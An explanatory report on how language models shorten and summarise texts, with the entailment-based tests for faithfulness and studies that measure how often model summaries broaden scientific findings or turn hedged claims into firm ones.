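# Shortening a text without changing its meaning: how language models do it, and how it differs from summarising

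## How faithful shortening differs from summarising

Faithful shortening means rewriting a text in fewer words while keeping every statement in it. Summarising means keeping only the statements that matter most for some purpose. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do both. The two are easy to mix up, partly because people often ask for them in the same words ("make this shorter").

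On 21 November 2024 an iPhone displayed an alert that read, in part, "Netanyahu arrested". Apple had recently added a feature that used a language model to condense notifications, and it had reduced three New York Times stories to one line. One of them reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but he had not been arrested. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* described the alert that December, though the BBC could not verify the screenshot. The same article covered a second alert, which carried the BBC's name and the false news that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. They returned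 in iOS 26 with a red warning, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines."

### Entailment in one direction and in both

Entailment separates faithful shortening from summarising. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is. The Netanyahu alert fails this test because a court can issue a warrant for a man who stays free. "Netanyahu arrest warrant" would have passed with one more word. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, give a similar example: a health director's remark that a case of rabies is *not* confirmed shares most of its words with "A case of rabies was confirmed" but does not entail it.

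For a summary, the test runs in one direction. The source must entail the summary, so the person or model writing it may leave things out but may add nothing. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), which presents a method in which several models debate whether a summary is faithful, uses this rule. For a faithful shortening the test also runs backwards: the short text must entail every claim of the source. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself, with its conditions and its degree of certainty. Write D for the source, S for the shorter text, B for the background knowledge a reader brings, and ⊨ for "entails":

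$$\text{summary:}\quad (D \wedge B) \models S$$

$$\text{faithful shortening:}\quad (D \wedge B) \models S \quad\text{and}\quad (S \wedge B) \models D$$

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis define a paraphrase by the same two conditions, so a faithful shortening is a shorter paraphrase. They point out that most research on "sentence compression" requires only that the original entail the shortened sentence. In their example, a person shortened a sentence containing "will attend the hearing on Friday, he said", keeping only Mother Catherine's name, age, position as mother superior, and the words "will attend". The original entails the short version, but someone who has only the short version can't tell what she will attend, when, or who said so.

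Whether a cut is faithful under these formulas depends heavily on B. An editor can cut "the Israeli prime minister" after Netanyahu's name if readers know who he is; otherwise the cut removes a claim. Faithfulness is therefore always relative to a reader. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) deals with the same problem in information that a summary adds. Its scheme for labelling summary sentences puts those supported by outside knowledge but not by the document in a separate class from plain fabrications.

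Everyday judgement is looser than the two-way test. In the corpus behind *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64% of the sentence pairs they had accepted as paraphrases. For 28% they found it in one direction only, and for 8% they found none. In one of the pairs with none, one sentence was about having a higher chance of getting something and the other was about getting it. People who accept that pair as paraphrases will also accept a shortened text that makes the same change.

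In *Conciseness*, Stahlberg, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define the stricter task for single sentences as making a sentence less wordy without changing its "meaning, intent or sentiment", so that it can replace the original. They compare this with summarising, using a news sentence in which a person involved in the talks said on Wednesday that Exxon and Mobil had discussed combining their operations. The summary leaves out the person and the day, and adds "possible merger". Their own model's version keeps the person, the day and the talks, and is only a few words shorter than the original.

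Mu and Lim (2022), in *Revision for Concision*, turn the priority of meaning over brevity into a formula. They score a revision by its grammar γ, its completeness of information ρ and its remaining wordiness ω, each between 0 and 1:

$$\chi = \alpha^2(\gamma - 1) + \alpha(\rho - 1) + (1 - \omega)$$

If α is large enough, any loss of information makes the score negative, no matter how many words the writer cuts. A formula like this would not suit summarising, which deliberately leaves out information to make a text shorter.

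### One sentence, three short versions

The following sentence is invented:

> In a trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, the inhaler may have cut night attacks by a fifth, though not among smokers, according to the manufacturer, which paid for the study.

It has 32 words. Its claims are:

1. The trial had 212 participants.
2. They were adults.
3. They had mild asthma.
4. The inhaler may have cut their night attacks.
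5. The size of that possible cut was a fifth.
6. Smokers saw no such cut.
7. The manufacturer is the source of these results.
8. The manufacturer paid for the study.

A faithful shortening could be: "In 212 mildly asthmatic adults, the inhaler may have cut night attacks by a fifth, except in smokers, says its maker, the trial's funder." This has 24 words, which gives a compression rate (source length divided by new length) of 1.3×. Claim recall, the share of the source's claims that a reader can still recover, is eight out of eight. The sentence is a little stiff, and not much more can be cut from it.

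For a reader who wants to know whom the inhaler might help, a good summary would be: "Its maker says the inhaler may have cut night attacks in adult non-smokers with mild asthma." It has 16 words, a 2× compression, and keeps four of the eight claims (adults, mild asthma, the possible cut, and the manufacturer as source). The phrase "adult non-smokers" does not fully preserve the exception, because it leaves open whether smokers benefited too. That loss is acceptable in a summary because the source still entails everything the summary says.

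A shortening has drifted if its meaning differs from the source's, as in "A trial of 212 adults shows that the inhaler cuts night-time asthma attacks by a fifth." This version is again 16 words long, a compression of 2×. On a strict count, it keeps three of the source's eight claims (the number, the adults and the fifth). A lenient grader might overlook the lost "may" and also credit the claim about night attacks, giving four out of eight, the same as the good summary. Claim recall measures only what the short text has kept. Detecting that the source never supported "shows" or "cuts" requires the reverse test, which checks whether the source entails the short text.

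### Why there is a minimum length

Suppose a user asks for the asthma sentence at 30% of its length "without changing the meaning". That allows nine words. "Inhaler may have cut night attacks, says its maker" fits but keeps only two of the eight claims. Telegraphic notes can keep all eight in 14 words, if hyphenated compounds count as one word: "212 mild-asthma adults: inhaler maybe cut night attacks a fifth, not smokers'; maker-reported, maker-funded". That is still 44% of the original length. To go lower, the writer has to drop claims or merge them. "A company study" merges who reported the result with who paid for it, so a reader can no longer separate the two.

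A counting argument shows that such a floor must exist. With a vocabulary of V words, there are fewer than Vⁿ⁺¹ different texts of at most n words. If writers need to express more distinct meanings than that, at least two meanings must share the same short text, which cannot be equivalent to both. The practical floor is far higher than this theoretical one because the shortened text must also be readable. File compressors such as zip get well below the practical floor and still allow exact recovery, but, as *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) notes of lossless methods, they produce a stream of bits that is no use to a human reader.

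How far a text can be shortened in practice without changing its meaning depends on how much padding it has. Stahlberg and colleagues asked annotators to tighten 2,000 Wikipedia sentences. The average fell from 23.7 words to 21.2 with minimal edits, and to 20.1 with freedom to rewrite, which is still 85% of the original. Mu and Lim collected 536 sentence pairs from university and college writing centres, which use wordy sentences to teach cutting. These fell from an average of 15.32 words to 9.86, or 64%. Even the nine sentences that needed deletion, replacement and restructuring together kept 45% of their length. Summaries in the usual research collections are generally shorter than a tenth of their documents, according to Mu and Lim. A long document can repeat itself across pages, which a single sentence can't, so a rambling report might shrink to 30% of its length with every claim intact,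 but a tight one won't.

The human editors didn't always preserve the meaning, even when they cut this little. One of the Wikipedia sentences describes Memco, a chain that Lucky Stores "also owned" and that had stores in the Chicago and Washington areas. In the freer rewrite, Lucky Stores operates Memco, and the stores are in the cities themselves. Stahlberg and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes dropped a little information they considered irrelevant. Mu and Lim give "this report studies ants" as the more concise form of a sentence about ants and their colonies, but it leaves out the colonies.

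A language model can help show how much padding is left in a text by measuring how predictable each character is. Stock phrases such as "Therefore," take few bits to store, and surprising content takes many. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its own solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but their stored size only halved, so each remaining character carried roughly twice as much information, and cutting one further character removes about twice as much as it did at the start. The fourfold reduction is not a rate for faithful shortening, because the researchers asked the model only to preserve enough to infer the correct answer, and the halved stored size suggests that it discarded some content along with the boilerplate.

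### Kinds of drift

A text shortened below the floor must lose or change some of the source's meaning, and this often happens well above the floor too. The table groups the ways a short text can depart from its source and illustrates each with a change to the asthma sentence.

| Kind of drift | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A claim, condition or exception disappears | "though not among smokers" is gone |
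| Overgeneralisation | A claim covers more people, times or situations | "adults with mild asthma" becomes "people with asthma" |
| Changed certainty | A claim becomes firmer (certainty inflation) or weaker | "may have cut" becomes "cut" |
| Reversed relation | An effect or a role flips | only smokers benefit |
| Replaced fact | One value, name or event takes the place of another | "a fifth" becomes "a quarter" |
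| Added claim | Something new appears | the inhaler becomes "safe" |
| Changed emphasis | The claims stay and their weight shifts | the funding moves to the front |

Most of these have a counterpart in the error list of *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026), which studies how to shorten prompts and chat histories so that a model can go on working from them. The paper names eight errors: omission, weakening (a hard rule turns vague), mutation (350 agents become "several agents"), polarity flip ("no assets" becomes "include assets"), scope error, the return of a choice that the user had rejected, the invented requirement, and the erasure of a safety boundary. The last is a kind of omission, listed separately because of the harm it can do. The list reflects the paper's focus on instructions. It includes weakening but not turning a hedge into a fact, which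 matters more in reports of research, and it also leaves out changes of emphasis.

Several kinds of change usually occur together. Mu and Lim illustrate their own system with a sentence from a scientific paper on image recognition. The original says that results on "some standard test sets" indicate that deep learning models match people at recognition. The system shortens this to "test results show that deep learning models can already reach human intelligence". This version drops the restriction to some test sets, strengthens "indicate" to "show", and turns a claim about recognition into one about the models as a whole, although the opening words about image recognition still limit it a little. Mu and Lim present this as a success, using matching colours to mark where the information is the same. The Apple alert is a simpler case, in which one fact was replaced and a warrant became an arrest.

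### Whether tone, order and emphasis count

Researchers who check summaries mostly ignore tone. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the model that grades sentences this instruction: "Stylistic paraphrasing is acceptable; only factual content matters." Stahlberg and colleagues include intent and sentiment in their definition, but acknowledge that this causes problems because length itself can carry meaning. A short message can signal an emergency, and Lincoln's brevity at Gettysburg was part of the speech's effect. Greater length can also carry meaning, so a company that cuts a page of apology to "We are sorry" keeps the central claim but insults the customer.

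Précis writing, for a long time a staple of school and civil-service examinations, has older rules for what a shortened text should keep. Handbooks usually set the length at about a third of the original and require the writer to use their own words and add no comment. The writer should keep the author's tone, the balance between the points and generally their order, but may drop examples, illustrations and ornament. A précis is therefore a summary by the entailment test, because the dropped examples contained claims. But its rules also protect tone, balance and order, which a claim-by-claim check doesn't cover.

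Emphasis, at least, can be part of a text's meaning. "The inhaler may have cut night attacks, but its maker paid for the study" and "Its maker paid for the study, but the inhaler may have cut night attacks" entail each other. Yet the first leaves a reader doubtful and the second leaves a reader hopeful, which could change whether someone tries the inhaler. A workable rule is to count order, tone and emphasis as meaning wherever changing them would lead the intended reader to a different conclusion, and as style elsewhere. Under this rule, a faithful shortening and the original must entail each other, but that is not always enough. Someone also has to judge what readers will conclude, and judges will sometimes disagree.

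### Wierda's argument that ChatGPT only shortens

Gerben Wierda, who writes about IT strategy and architecture, distinguished the two tasks differently. In *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* (2024), he argued that "ChatGPT doesn't summarise" but instead shortens the text it is given. In his view, summarising requires understanding a text well enough to see which point the rest of it serves, while shortening does not. The technologist Ben Werdmuller shared the argument as a warning to newsrooms considering using AI to write their articles' takeaways, since the model might well miss the main points.

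Wierda uses "shorten" to describe a failure in which a text gets smaller with no regard for what mattered in it. Faithful shortening keeps every point, so it cannot miss the main one. In this report's terms, ChatGPT had produced a summary and selected its points badly.

The evidence for such a general claim is thin. It consists of one example from ChatGPT in 2024, and the product has moved through several generations of models since. One bad summary shows that the system could fail, but not how often or why. A model that understood nothing would probably miss the main point, but so would one given a vague request and no information about what the reader wanted the summary for. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to tell the model the summary's purpose and test it on many documents, including some whose main point appears in an unlikely place or contradicts what is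 usually written on the subject.

Wierda was still right that selecting what to include is a separate skill, and that a short text can be fluent even if its content is poorly chosen. A useless summary can pass the entailment test. "The trial had 212 participants" follows from the asthma sentence, but it would help almost nobody. A summary must also be judged on whether it includes what is important for its purpose, and a point's importance doesn't follow from how much space it takes up in the text.

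He was wrong that shortening needs no understanding, or at least was using the word in a much weaker sense. To keep every claim, an editor has to see that "though not among smokers" limits the result and that "according to the manufacturer" applies to the whole sentence, and then work out which words can be cut without changing either. The alert about Netanyahu included the story's one obvious main point but confused a warrant with an arrest.

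## Scientific findings that become broader in summaries

Research papers limit their claims. For example, a paper might report that a drug worked at a certain dose, in a certain group of patients, over a certain number of weeks. If a summary leaves out one of those limits, its claim is broader than the paper's. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries by ten language models.

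Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other multidisciplinary journals.

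The researchers used three prompts for the abstracts. The first was a plain request for a summary. The second added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

### What counted as a broader claim

Two specialists in corpus analysis and science communication coded the sources and the summaries using the same rules. They marked a text as "generalized" if its results included at least one of three kinds of claim, and as "restricted" otherwise.

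| Kind of claim | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" (ChatGPT-4) |
| Present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
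| Recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for patients with existing heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A generic is a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or number in it. Generics can be true despite exceptions. "Birds can fly" survives the penguin, in an example from Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*. This makes it hard to pin down how much a generic covers. A past-tense result describes the people in the study, and the present tense extends it to people now. A recommendation goes further by telling readers to act, which the researchers may have deliberately avoided. (In the diet example they had come close to it themselves.)

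Some of these changes matter much more than others. In a mild case, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, but kept the restriction to adults with obesity. A more serious case involved a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people. In the source, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was "superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks, without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes. It left out the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it called the drug safe although the source's conclusion contained nothing about safety.

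To check the coding, Peters and Chin-Yee had a third researcher apply the rules to 100 texts without knowing where each came from. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on kappa, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high, so different people can apply the rules consistently. Peters and Chin-Yee mention blinding only for the third coder, so the other two may have known which texts came from models.

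The rules also depend heavily on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a text that contains one also contains a present-tense claim. In the published breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that changed from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt. For these models at least, the headline rate effectively counts summaries that changed tense, some of which also lost other limits on the findings.

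### How often each model did it

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of all 100 abstracts contained one, so a model that matched its sources would score about 20.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
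| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Those percentages are the table's entries minus the 20 abstracts that were already broad, and range from DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20) to LLaMA 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20). If anything, they understate the problem, because only the other 80 abstracts were restricted and could be broadened. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of those 80 and narrowed only two of the 20 broad ones.

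These results are mainly about medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, so the models could add one to only the remaining 12. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised the abstracts with the simple prompt, the number with a generalised conclusion rose from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts and from 88 to 91 for the others. The newer models summarised only medical texts.

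Claude 2 matched its sources almost exactly. Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, nor did GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. The case for that recommendation is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries doubled the count to 40. ChatGPT-4.5 had a count of 41, yet the paper lists it among the six models that differed significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the threshold of 0.025 that the paper sets for this analysis. It makes more sense to place both in the middle of the models tested.

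Newer models generally did worse than older ones from the same developer. With the simple prompt, the count rose from 19 to 31 to 40 across the Claude models and from 51 to 89 for LLaMA. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell with ChatGPT-4.5.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries were too broad at 0.7, about a fifth would be too broad at 0. Most chat apps don't let users change the temperature, so lowering it is mainly an option for people who use a model through code.

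The prompt asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a machine version of "ironic rebound", in which people told not to think of something end up thinking of it, but they didn't test this. Ironic rebound can't fully explain DeepSeek's results, because DeepSeek also got worse with the step-by-step prompt, which didn't warn against inaccuracy. Length may also have contributed, since one broad claim is enough to mark a whole text as generalised. Longer summaries therefore have more chances to fail, and the regressions did not adjust for length. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought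 that deeper work on prompts might have improved or clarified the results. The researchers acknowledge that three prompts are few. They found that one particular instruction made generalised conclusions more common in most of the models they tried it on, which doesn't show that requests for accuracy generally have this effect.

### Comparison with human writers

For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by medical experts for other experts. They compared these with summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and found an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

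The paper glosses this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 20% of the expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion. Their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of the model summaries. That is 2.7 times as many, not five. If the experts' share were 50%, the models' would be 83%. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of percentages only when generalised conclusions are rare. With the experts at 20%, the interval around 4.85 would put the models' share between 43% and 66%.

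An odds ratio also doesn't measure how many claims in a summary were too broad, how overbroad they were, or whether any were false. The 4.85 figure is an average over very different models. The paper's regression coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 summaries came from ChatGPT-4, which did the task three times, with odds ratios between 3.2 and 6.5. A different mix of models would have produced a different average. The study tested no Claude models.

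The human-written summaries in the comparison, from *Journal Watch*, were unusually careful and did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. By contrast, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies showing that press releases, the main link between universities and the media, have a significant tendency to sensationalise the papers they describe. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier findings that both scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise or exaggerate. They expect this to happen more where writers have a reason to "hype" results to win attention or funding. They did not compare the models with press officers on the same papers, and that gap could be much smaller than 4.85 or disappear.

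### Possible causes

The researchers propose that models learned from their training text to broaden findings. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee points out that human experts also overgeneralise, for example from Western samples to all people. The 88 broad abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals fit this explanation.

Another proposed explanation is that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident answers that seem to apply to everyone. Developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer, so this preference would gradually lead the model to produce fewer hedged or very exact answers. Peters and Chin-Yee also mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages a skill that the model had before.

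The researchers tested none of these explanations. Their only support for the rater explanation is that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, did better than most of the other new models. But this is only one model, and a preview may well have gone through the same rating process as a finished product. A proper test would compare a single model's summaries of the same abstracts before and after the rating stage. The researchers did test temperature and prompt wording, but those only change how often the problem appears.

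### Whether a summary may drop the limits

Matt Grawitch, who writes a newsletter series on AI and human decision making, responds to these findings in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He accepts the counts of broadened claims but objects to calling those claims errors. He argues that the coding detects any departure from the source's wording, so it can't separate an exaggeration from an inference that most scientists would accept. He adds that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, while discussion sections routinely go much further, especially in the social sciences. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so on his view the researchers judged the summaries by the rules of a different genre.

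He is right that the coding treats a harmless change of tense and the dulaglutide sentence alike. Peters and Chin-Yee say that they did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted, and that generics can make science easier to understand. But omitting a claim, such as the one about body mass, only makes a summary incomplete, whereas dropping a limit broadens the claim that remains. Without "26 weeks", the claim about blood sugar covers years that nobody studied, and the source no longer entails it. The writer can usually avoid this by adding "in this trial".

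The premise that abstracts are cautious is also doubtful for medicine. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The ratings come from one model and measure strength, which isn't quite the same as breadth. Still, Grawitch's description seems to fit the social sciences better than the medical papers that make up most of the 2025 study.

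*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers notice the difference. Its 432 participants read one-sentence findings from psychology and biomedicine, drawn from a set of 18. Each finding had three versions: a generic one ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), one in the past tense, and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each sentence applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each did the same task 50 times.

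Across all groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 higher. So a cardiologist can write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with the usual limits in mind, and a patient will take it to cover more people than the cardiologist meant. Both models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by one point. Peters and colleagues suggest this is another reason generics appear so often in model summaries, though their data are correlational.

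This answers part of the objection, since the wording does change how widely readers think a finding applies. The differences are modest, however, and participants saw each sentence without context. Their ratings may also reflect how broad a sentence sounded more than how widely they believed the finding applied. Laypeople rated past-tense findings only somewhat below generics, so a change of tense alone probably misleads them less than the high rates in the 2025 study suggest. Instructing models to summarise in the past tense might therefore help lay readers less than Peters and Chin-Yee hoped when they recommended it to developers.

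The follow-up also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% the bare generic, which suggests that readers don't want summaries to generalise for them. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 26 of its 50 runs, often because it was direct and easier for non-experts. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched the humans'.

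Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a summary should be judged by whether a reader can recover the context it removed. This is a more useful standard than either strict fidelity or free interpretation. Readers can tell from "In a 26-week trial, the drug beat placebo" that there are details to look up, while "The drug is effective" gives no sign that anything is missing.

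### Results from 2026 models

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 study on current models. Grawitch tried its three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same kinds of generalisation. He calls this anecdotal, and he tested only one document.

The nearest large test looked at research reports that language-model agents wrote from many documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted each report's main conclusions and collected evidence for and against them from the documents it cited. A model judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, the share scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for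 Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. In one recurring pattern, the agents presented a result from one setup as a general conclusion.

Some of this happened because the models often never saw the qualifications. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then supplied the full documents, which comes closer to ordinary summarising, but Sonnet 5's share fell only from 61% to 51%. Instructions to match claims to the evidence lowered it to 44% without the documents and 25% with them. Luna's share fell from 29% to 12% with both the instructions and the documents. Asking for care helped here, but the instructions, models and task all differ from those of 2025, so it isn't clear which of them explains the different result.

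In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists gave summaries by experts and by Anthropic's Sonnet almost identical marks for correctness, 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10, but did not grade breadth separately. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six measures. All three models did worst on claims that could not be traced to the trial record, a category that includes additions as well as overstated results.

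In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that models could recognise most of their own overstatements when they checked the sources separately. He asked current OpenAI and Anthropic models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions, all taken from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases, an answer presented a cited paper as covering the whole question or all but one part of it, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34. A second pass that compares each result with its source might also catch much of the broadening in ordinary summaries, although Zyskind did not test those.

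## Tentative claims that become firmer when reworded

Rewording can make a claim firmer even if the claim still covers the same people, as when "may have cut" becomes "cut" in the asthma sentence. Expressions that mark a claim as tentative, such as "may", "appears" and "suggests", are called hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when they reword it.

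Most of the experiments use single sentences, so there was little need to leave anything out. In one example, a radiologist describing a chest X-ray gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence to say that COPD was the cause. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for COPD.

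### How the researchers measured certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. If x₀ is the original and x₁ the model's version, the change is δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀). Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, which is certainty inflation, and a downward part:

$$\text{CD} = P(\delta > 0) + P(\delta < 0)$$

Scoring each text separately and subtracting worked badly. A classifier from earlier research gave "suggested the importance of" a certainty of 0.997 and "strongly support the importance of" 0.999, which left almost no room for a difference. The researchers therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly:

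1. The judge receives the texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without learning which is the original.
2. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each.
3. It chooses one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
4. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order.
5. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

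The answers from the two orders conflicted for 7 to 18% of the science rewrites, depending on the model and task. A stronger model reviewed these conflicts, rated half of them ties and reached no verdict on another third, so treating them all as ties seems reasonable.

An early version of the judge recognised 99 of 100 sentences that models had deliberately made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had deliberately made more certain. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, towards more certainty in nine and less in four. Some of those shifts may have been real, since models had written the "equal" versions too. Even so, a model that preserved certainty perfectly might not score 0% on this measure.

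The researchers also asked 129 people to compare a total of 240 pairs of scientific sentences. The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while a typical annotator's correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The judge is therefore at least as good a guide to the average reader as one randomly chosen person, though that is a fairly low standard.

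Because of this disagreement, the overall rates are less certain than the direction of the shifts. Random mistakes by the judge turn some ties into shifts, which raises the total, but they go in both directions and so tend to obscure any tendency to strengthen claims. This reasoning doesn't apply to a judge biased towards seeing inflation. The total also depends heavily on whether slight shifts count. In the task with the most distortion, rewriting findings as news, it ranged from 44.3 to 75.3% across models. Counting only the "clearly" answers reduced the range to 4.3 to 15.6%, but four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them.

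### Results for single sentences

The models reworded 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers had selected as uncertain. They paraphrased every finding and sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for a patient. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of rewrites with any shift in certainty. The last two show the number of upward shifts for each downward one.

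| Model | Science paraphrase | Science news | Radiology paraphrase | Radiology simplified | Up/down, science | Up/down, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

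Three of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4-nano did so only in radiology. Llama strengthened and weakened science claims about equally often, but mostly weakened radiology claims. Llama's radiology result may depend on the judge, because a second certainty classifier, which found fewer shifts overall, rated 11.8% of Llama's radiology paraphrases as more certain than the originals and 1.2% as less certain.

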